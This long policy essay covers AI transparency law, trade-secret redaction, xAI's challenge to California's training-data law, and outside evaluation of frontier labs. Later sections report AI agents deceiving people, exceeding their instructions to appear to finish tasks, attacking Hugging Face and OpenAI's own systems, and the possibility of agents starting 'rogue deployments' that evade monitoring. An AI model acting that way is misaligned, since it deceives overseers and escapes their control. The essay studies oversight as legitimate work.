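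A federal law might also replace parts of the state laws. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a broader arrangement in Illinois that also covers audits and measures against catastrophic risk. Under such a federal rule, a lab could prepare one report instead of four.

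### The government's secret testing framework

States have been requiring labs to publish more, but the federal government has kept its rules for reviewing AI models secret. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for voluntary reviews of models in the 30 days before release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

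Reed Albergotti of Semafor defended the secrecy. He thinks there is not yet much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify that an AI model is safe, and compares the present with aviation in the 1920s. He believes the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help it attack and defend computer systems. A government would normally keep that kind of information private.

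This is a good reason to keep the findings about a particular model secret, and perhaps the tests too, since a lab that knew them could train a model to pass. It's a much weaker reason to hide which models the government reviews or how long a review can last. If the review can't certify that a model is safe, the public should know that too, because customers may assume it is when a lab says it completed a federal review. The comparison with aviation also partly supports publication, since publishing the findings of crash investigations helped make flying safer.

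De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. To show why these questions matter, she cites events from the summer of 2026. An export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days without warning to customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access to models under review, but the government had not published how it chose them.

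De Mooy's proposal resembles the old export rules for encryption. The government published the key length above which a product needed approval, but kept its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it would publish the capabilities or computing power that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. Developers might design models to fall just below a published threshold, so De Mooy would let officials update it and consider other signs of danger. She also wants the government to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, for how long and with what results, and to announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

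Secrecy also weakens the incentive a review could create. In the disclosure model, a good lab gains by proving its quality. If outsiders don't know what the government tests or what counts as passing, a careful lab can't use the review to distinguish itself from a careless one. Large labs that have seen the framework can still plan their releases around it, but their smaller competitors can't.

The reviews are voluntary, so a lab can in principle refuse, and an executive order can't create new legal duties unless Congress has already granted the power. But De Mooy suspects that labs cooperate because refusing would be worse for them. She also cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. If the reports are true, the public lost a source of independent information just as the government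 was gaining access to more models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement for the companies to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court.

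An external auditor could correct one of the main faults of voluntary disclosure, that labs report on themselves. An audit would inform a company's directors, but outsiders would benefit only if they could see the auditor's conclusions, or at least learn when the company had ignored them. The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely advertised that it was following the Accord, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that stopped following it and made no claims about it would run much less risk.

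## Trade secrets as a limit on mandatory disclosure

A law that makes labs publish information about their models may force them to reveal trade secrets, which American law treats as property. California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets labs remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. The state's law on training data has no such clause, and xAI has asked the courts to block it.

### What a lab can claim as a trade secret

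Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) points out that this definition covers much more than weights and algorithmic secrets. A lab could also claim its training data, the standing instructions it gives a model, its research ideas or its business strategy as trade secrets.

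Failed experiments can qualify as trade secrets too. Suppose a lab spends $20 million finding out that a training method doesn't work. A rival that hears about the failure can avoid spending the same money, so the lab keeps an advantage by saying nothing.

Even the existence of a capability can be a trade secret. If a lab gets a model to do something its rivals think is years away, those rivals would benefit from learning that it is possible, even without learning how. The lab loses this secret once customers can see the capability for themselves, so the trade secret claim matters most while the model is used only inside the lab.

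A lab can also claim that the way it combined public information is a trade secret. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a 2006 ruling by a federal court in California that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. A lab that trained only on public websites could still keep secret which ones it chose and in what proportions.

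A trade secret has to be valuable to competitors, so the definition doesn't cover everything a company would like to hide. OpenAI took 91 days to notice the wallet incident, which is embarrassing, but knowing this would hardly help a rival build a better model. A company might still claim that such a fact is a trade secret. Hattingh mentions companies that have claimed trade secrecy for the diversity of their workforce. Often nobody knows whether a claim is valid until a court decides.

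### How redaction works in the American laws

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state also leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

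No official has to approve these redactions. SB 53 gives the state no routine access to the full framework, and it sets up no procedure for officials or the public to contest a redaction. The attorney general could sue, arguing that a redaction was unnecessary, and seek the full text during the lawsuit. But he would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version.

Hattingh criticized bills in four states before any became law, so some of his criticisms need updating. He objected that the bills let companies redact any trade secret, however important to public safety, and set no standard for what sufficiently justifies a redaction. Both objections still apply to SB 53.

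Hattingh's account of who could see the full text is more out of date. In the New York bill he examined, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request it. Under the final law, New York's new AI office might use its rule-making power to ask for redacted passages. Illinois will be able to ask for the full audit reports, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge whether something is really a trade secret. Illinois bans financial ties between auditors and developers, but this addresses only part of his concern.

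A lab can follow these rules honestly and still leave the public poorly informed. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not then judge whether the test was any good.

### How the European rules differ

Labs that sign the European Union's Code of Practice give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted safety framework, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. A lab can remove sensitive commercial information from a summary it publishes, but EU officials can compare that summary with the original, which Californian officials cannot routinely do.

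The AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. Under the Act's introductory recitals, the summary should be broad but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. A developer would name its main data collections and describe the rest in general terms.

Members of the public can ask the Commission for documents it holds. It must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The person asking has to show that such an interest exists, which is difficult without having seen the document.

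### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value, so a law that forces publication may amount to a taking.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto made pesticides and had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. Congress changed the rules on confidentiality twice, and the Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

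| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No explicit promise | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Promised confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Allowed disclosure of health and safety data | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto submitted its data because the government had promised to keep it secret, and the government could not break that promise without paying. After 1978, the company knew the government might publish its data but submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products. Disclosure could therefore be a taking of the earlier data but not of the later data.

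The law stayed in force because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. Hattingh incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of it.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court gave companies more protection. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report their products' ingredients and allowed the state to publish them if doing so could reduce public health risks. The court struck down the law. It found that the companies could reasonably expect confidentiality, even though nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

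The two decisions differ on whether a company's trade secrets are protected when the law hasn't promised confidentiality. Philip Morris got protection, but Monsanto got none for the data it submitted before 1972, partly because people had long been concerned about pesticides and governments had long regulated them. An AI lab will argue that it resembles the tobacco companies, since hardly any law required it to disclose its methods when it developed them. A state will reply that AI, like pesticides, has obvious dangers, so labs should have expected regulation. *Reilly* doesn't bind the federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, but a court there might protect trade secrets as strongly.

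A state can reduce the risk by offering something in return for disclosure, as the pesticide law did. Hattingh suggests a registration or protection from some lawsuits. He thinks access to a state's market might be enough, but Massachusetts lost even though the tobacco companies were free to sell there.

### How a promise of secrecy limits later laws

Because of these cases, the redaction clauses that states write now could make stronger disclosure laws harder to pass later. Suppose a lab develops a safety test in 2026 and redacts it under SB 53, and then in 2028 California removes the trade-secret exemption and orders labs to publish every test they have used since 2026. The lab would argue that it invested in the test on the understanding that the test could stay secret, much as Monsanto submitted its data between 1972 and 1978.

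California could reasonably reply that Monsanto gave its data to the government in return for a promise, whereas SB 53 only allows labs to leave something out of one kind of document. But the court in *Reilly* protected companies that had even less to rely on than these labs do.

The state could largely avoid the dispute by applying the new rule only to tests that labs develop after it passes. Labs would then know the terms in advance, as Monsanto did after 1978, but the public would learn nothing about older tests, even those still in use. Legislators could also write into today's laws that the permission to redact is temporary and creates no right to future secrecy. A government body that promises confidentiality to get labs to submit models for voluntary review could limit its promise in the same way, since a later law requiring publication of those submissions would otherwise break an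 explicit promise.

### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is the first AI disclosure law to face a serious test of these arguments. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) prints long extracts from the court's order, including the 12 topics the summary must cover:

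| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether it bought or licensed them; when it collected the data; when it first used them |
| Content | Number of data points; their types; whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information |
| Use | How the data serve the system's purpose; whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them; whether it used synthetic data |

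The developer may give the number of data points as a range. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It applies to companies of any size and covers models released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings. She might learn from the developer's summary which sources to check and for what years, but the summary doesn't have to list individual works.

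OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries. xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited summary that it says reveals no trade secrets. It fears the state will demand more.

### xAI's three claims

xAI's first claim is that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. The company says the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them all qualify. If rivals knew which sources it used, they could acquire the ones they lacked. It says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements, secure storage and access only for employees who need it.

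xAI makes two arguments that mandatory disclosure is a taking. The first treats disclosure as an outright seizure, because the owner of a trade secret has the right to exclude others from it and publication ends that right completely. The second relies on the test for regulations that reduce the value of property without seizing it. Under that test, courts weigh several factors, including the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI says it began developing models in early 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced, and expected existing trade-secret law to protect its work.

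That argument is stronger for some models than for others. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025, so xAI knew about the law for at least part of the time it spent preparing them. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a court could protect some of the older data but not the newer data. Even for the older models, xAI would be relying on general trade-secret law rather than a promise by the state never to require disclosure.

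Second, the company claims that the law compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Third, it claims that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how detailed a high-level summary must be.

### Why the court refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. To get the injunction, xAI had to show it was likely to win. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

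The judge accepted that datasets, and details about them, could be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own were. He criticized the company's "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026) and complained about "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets (PPC Land, 2026). It had not alleged that it used a dataset nobody else had, that its datasets were notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

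A company may hesitate to describe a secret in court, even to protect it. But courts can keep such evidence confidential, and xAI itself cited a protective order for training data in a case against OpenAI. A company would have a stronger claim if it identified a particular dataset, showed that rivals don't know about it, and explained why even a general summary would reveal it.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient when the speech gives customers information about a product. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably fell into that category and applied an intermediate test, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under this test, but not a likelihood. On vagueness,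 he noted that the law lists what a summary must contain and that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

The published summaries may weaken the takings claim further. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them, xAI would have to explain why publishing a similar summary would destroy a trade secret when its competitors kept theirs. But the public would also learn less, because a summary general enough to be useless to rivals may lack the detail the illustrator needs.

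### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It argues that even a partial list of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI still hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

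Several groups filed briefs supporting California. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the summary to a food ingredient label, which lists what is in a product without revealing to competitors how to make it. The comparison works well against the free-speech claim, since courts regularly uphold such labels. It is less helpful on trade secrets, because the companies in *Reilly* were protecting their ingredient lists.

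*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position when they heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them also asked California where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The lower court has paused its proceedings in the meantime.

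A 2025 Ninth Circuit decision suggests how the judges may reason. The court upheld an Oregon law on drug prices that lets the state publish a company's trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The drug makers had challenged the law as a whole, so a company could still object to a particular disclosure. But the precedent makes it harder for xAI to argue that every forced disclosure is a taking.

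On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of California's climate disclosure laws. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but not supply-chain emissions or climate-related financial risks. A summary of training data seems more like the emissions figures companies must still report, since it consists of facts about the company's own product. SB 53's assessments of catastrophic risk depend more on judgement, so they might face a stricter legal test.

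The free-speech claim threatens other AI laws more than the takings claim does, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* also concludes. SB 53 already lets labs redact trade secrets, so they have little basis for a takings claim against it. But redaction would not protect the law if the court ruled on free-speech grounds that states can rarely compel companies to describe their products.

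### Two proposals for limiting redactions

Hattingh proposes two changes to laws like SB 53. The first, a public-interest exception, would bar a lab from redacting a trade secret if the public needed the information to understand a catastrophic risk or how the lab manages it, unless publishing it would endanger public safety or national security. The second would require the lab to submit its redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The lab could then defend a challenged redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.

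The main objection to mandatory disclosure is that companies invest less when they can't keep the results to themselves. xAI makes this argument about AB 2013, noting that trade secrets have protected inventions from fertilisers to aircraft parts. The argument is much weaker against Hattingh's exception, because labs spend most of their research money on making models more capable, and the public seldom needs to know a training method to judge whether a lab has tested for a dangerous ability. Hattingh would also allow the law to say that weights remain exempt.

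The objection is more serious for safety tests, which the exception could well cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faster test would cost $4 million to develop. It would save the lab $3 million on its own testing and give it an advantage worth another $2 million while rivals had to use slower tests. The lab would develop the test if it could keep it secret, but not if it had to publish it. An exception meant to inform people about safety could then reduce safety work.

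A state could avoid this by paying the lab $2 million for its lost advantage, roughly what the takings clause would require anyway. If four rivals each saved $1 million by using the published test, the payment would be worthwhile even without counting any reduction in risk. The state could also let the lab disclose only what the test measures and how often it fails, and withhold the technique that makes it fast. Hattingh's exception would apply only when no such alternative would inform the public adequately.

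Another weakness of the exception, which Hattingh partly acknowledges, is that labs would keep considerable freedom over what to put in a safety framework. A lab that never writes down the details of a test has nothing to redact, so a strict rule on redactions could lead to vaguer documents.

Contesting redactions should do little harm to investment, because a lab would keep its genuine trade secrets and lose only the ability to hide other information by calling it a trade secret. However, the attorney general would need staff who understand AI, and an office holding the secrets of several labs would attract spies. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already lets the government challenge a company's claim of secrecy and lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

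Neither change would achieve much alone. If no one could contest redactions, each lab would decide for itself whether the public interest outweighed its own. The attorney general would have to accept the redaction of Hattingh's imagined safety test if the law had no exception, because the test is a trade secret. Hattingh considers the exception more urgent, because the longer labs invest under laws that promise secrecy, the easier it will be for them to claim a right to it. A state that isn't ready to decide exactly what labs must reveal could still pass a general exception now and apply it only to future models.

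## Telling regulators, auditors and rivals without telling everyone

A lab that can't safely publish something can still show it to people who promise to keep it confidential. It can also publish part of it now or all of it later. In each case, someone outside the lab may see more than the public does, and the public has to trust that person or the lab about what it hasn't seen.

### Delays, confidential annexes and reports to regulators

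A lab that delays publishing a report, for instance until it has repaired a weakness, asks the public to trust that it will eventually publish and that nobody needs the information sooner. Outsiders who don't know the report exists can't complain if it never appears, so the lab could announce at the start that it has one and when it will release it. It could also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but once the report is out, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the lab hasn't changed the text.

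A lab can instead publish a summary immediately and keep the details in a confidential annex, but readers have to trust that the summary is fair. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all of it new and some of it alarming. His moderately favourable verdict still depended on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst, since even a long report can be selective.

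Someone who has seen a lab's confidential material can tell the public whether it supports the lab's claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's previous risk report. The section argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator that depends on a lab for access can therefore still disagree with it in public, although readers can't check how the confidential material affected the evaluator's judgement.

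Regulators already receive some confidential reports by law. The public has to trust officials to read, understand and act on them. Officials may fail to do so if they have too few experts or want to protect a national industry, or if secrecy rules stop them from warning anyone. A regulator could at least publish figures on how many reports it questioned and how often it demanded changes, much like the annual figures De Mooy wants for federal reviews.

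### Outside tests of a finished model

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI had given outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access for this testing. The access was fairly deep, since at least one evaluator could use a version of the model without safety filters or without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

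Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, thinks tests of a model's final version come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may do serious harm inside the lab long before release. Many risks depend on the lab's monitoring and working habits, which an evaluator can't assess by questioning a model. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo adds that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

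Even a simple test requires one side to trust the other with a secret. The lab could train its model on the evaluator's questions if it had them, and the evaluator could leak the model's weights if it had those. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini model in which Google and AVERI, an institute that develops audits of AI companies, tried to avoid both problems. Google never saw the questions, AVERI never saw the weights, and both relied on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of which software it is running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

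AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The public therefore learned that such a test is feasible, but not how Gemini did. The method required AVERI to trust Google at some points, and even a perfect version would not show how Google uses its models internally.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as their models, and on 19 May it published the first Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their best internal models and shared private information, such as how they used those models.

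METR concluded that AI agents inside a lab plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

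METR based this on evidence that the agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much worse at stealth and strategy. The agents also routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

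Some of the evidence could only have come from the companies. A lab can monitor a model more easily if the model has to reason in ordinary language, so METR asked whether any of the models could think at length in a form people can't read. All four companies said none could. METR also tested how models performed without written reasoning, and concluded that monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. Readers can examine the tests, but they have to take the companies' word about how they built the models.

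Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, later explained in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) how METR got such answers. METR first worked out the argument it wanted to make about risk, then wrote a questionnaire to gather the information that argument needed. Each question had to be obviously connected to the risk that models would act against their developers' wishes. Her contacts at each company passed the answers up to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received a formal reply.

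This procedure ruled out the broad questions that might have uncovered something unexpected. METR could ask about unreadable reasoning because that was already a concern, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. This is a serious limitation in a young field, because an evaluator who may ask only about known dangers will probably miss some of the others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, whereas nobody can do this for the most advanced AI.

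The companies could also redact anything they had shared. For months, until they had finished redacting, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many points it hadn't considered. Confidentiality therefore delayed criticism that could have improved the report while METR was still writing it.

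The published report also leaves out some basic facts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) notes that METR does not say whether it tested Claude Mythos Preview, then the best-known powerful model that the public couldn't use. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reassuring findings apply to that model.

A report of this kind also becomes outdated quickly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two exercises.

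### How much METR could publish about the Hugging Face attack

After the attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

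OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine similar behaviour in training since May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes would work. Readers would need answers to most of these questions to know whether something similar could happen again.

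On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other investigators could use the same kind of check whenever a lab chooses the evidence, though this one still relied on OpenAI's record of messages.

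The investigators had the agents' unedited reasoning and quoted more than 100 passages from it in their private report. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotes, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. The paraphrasing matters most for questions about motive, because whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong can depend on its exact words, and a reader of a paraphrase has to rely on the investigator's interpretation.

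METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't see what was removed, but they can tell that METR doesn't think it would change the findings. Labs and evaluators could easily include a statement like this in every redacted report.

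The investigators also reported having to leave much of the reading to AI agents because the transcripts were so long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and might have lied without the investigators noticing. Because METR disclosed these weaknesses, readers can place less weight on the findings that depended most on the agents.

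METR also admitted that it had considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some decisions about editing and redaction. It stood by its claims, but any evaluator who needs an invitation will feel this pressure. Air crash investigators have legal powers to get evidence and can publish their findings without an airline's approval. An equivalent body for AI could investigate serious incidents without worrying about its next invitation.

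### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, rather than only announcing that a lab's safety practices are adequate. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

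Cotra's first reason is that labs need to learn from one another. A lab can't copy a rival's monitoring if it knows only that the monitoring exists, and published reports seldom contain enough detail. Her second reason is that outside scientists can contribute only if they know what is happening. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than lab employees from faster AI progress, so they may weigh safety against speed differently. Her third reason is that evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it worked carefully or was too friendly to the company that gave it access.

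Security is a good reason to withhold some of this evidence, such as exactly how a monitor works. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that malicious actors could use some safety information, and that other information, such as computing and training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is closer to Cotra's position than to publishing only a verdict.

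The two sides disagree mainly about how much to remove. Security often justifies withholding details only until the lab has fixed a weakness, whereas commercial secrecy can justify withholding them for longer. OpenAI's limit of 30 excerpts is hard to justify as protection against distillation, since the campaigns Anthropic reported involved millions of exchanges and another 70 short passages would be almost useless as training data. Those passages might have revealed something about OpenAI's training methods, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

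Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't release its prompts or code, partly because it was short of time. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That seems a little optimistic, because she could read the original transcripts and question OpenAI's researchers.

Evaluators also disagree about what they should look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public reports. Cotra thinks most of the labs' current claims are too vague for this, and that evaluators should first investigate more freely and produce better evidence. The two approaches are fairly compatible. Nobody can check a claim that a lab "monitors its agents appropriately", but an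 open-ended investigation might show which agents the monitors miss. The lab could then claim that its monitors cover every agent, which an evaluator could test.

### Sharing between labs

If publishing the details would reveal too much, a lab could send them only to other labs, which have the expertise to understand them. The public would have to trust that the labs had told each other about the serious problems and that the recipients had acted on them.

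Cotra says that labs have tried to share evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Competition law is one legal problem, since rivals that exchange confidential plans can look like a cartel. Each lab also has a reason to say as little as possible while learning from the rest, and a detailed account of a safety failure may reveal how the model works. As a result, researchers at one company mostly learn about another's safety work from what it publishes.

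An evaluator that works with several labs can partly solve this problem. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR collected answers from four competing labs that probably wouldn't have shared them with each other, and published findings that all four could use. But when an evaluator holds four labs' secrets, its security matters almost as much as the labs' own.

### How far labs have admitted embedded evaluators

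An embedded evaluator works inside a lab, with access similar to an employee's. It can follow a model through training, talk to staff and look into things nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

By late November, both companies had arranged to work with outside assessors. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but says the agreements don't provide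 the employee-level access that Altman promised. The agreements may satisfy the White House Accord, which asked for less. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it could still go further.

The METR team at Anthropic has six members. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still investigate a few questions thoroughly, but the public shouldn't take their silence about everything else as reassurance.

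Some evaluators also have other business with the lab. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR accepts no payment for this work but does accept free model access, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation.

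Evaluators also need employees to speak to them freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But even an unfounded fear of dismissal could stop employees from mentioning the problems an embedded evaluator is there to find. A lab could reduce that fear by stating in writing what its staff may tell evaluators.

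Because these arrangements are voluntary, a lab can end or narrow them when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. The public would find out only if the evaluator kept the right to say so. An agreement should therefore let the evaluator announce what it asked to see, what the lab refused and whether its access has changed, even if it can't explain the details.

### Letting everyone see the research

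The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, goes much further. Its Plan A is a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of falling behind. The plan includes what the group calls total research transparency, which would make public almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code, experimental results and model designs. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models.

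The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. All advanced research would take place in special data centres that limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take 23 days even if a thief had the whole connection, while copying a few megabytes of training code would take seconds. The limit would therefore help protect the weights when combined with other security, but would do almost nothing to protect methods.

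Cotra thinks this would make it almost trivial to check whether a lab follows an agreed practice, because people could look. Regulators would not have to define every exception in advance, since researchers at rival companies could point out when someone was breaking the spirit of a rule. A company would find it much harder to secretly train a model to serve the company's interests. Labs would also have less reason to develop a dangerous technique for commercial advantage, because their rivals would see it immediately.

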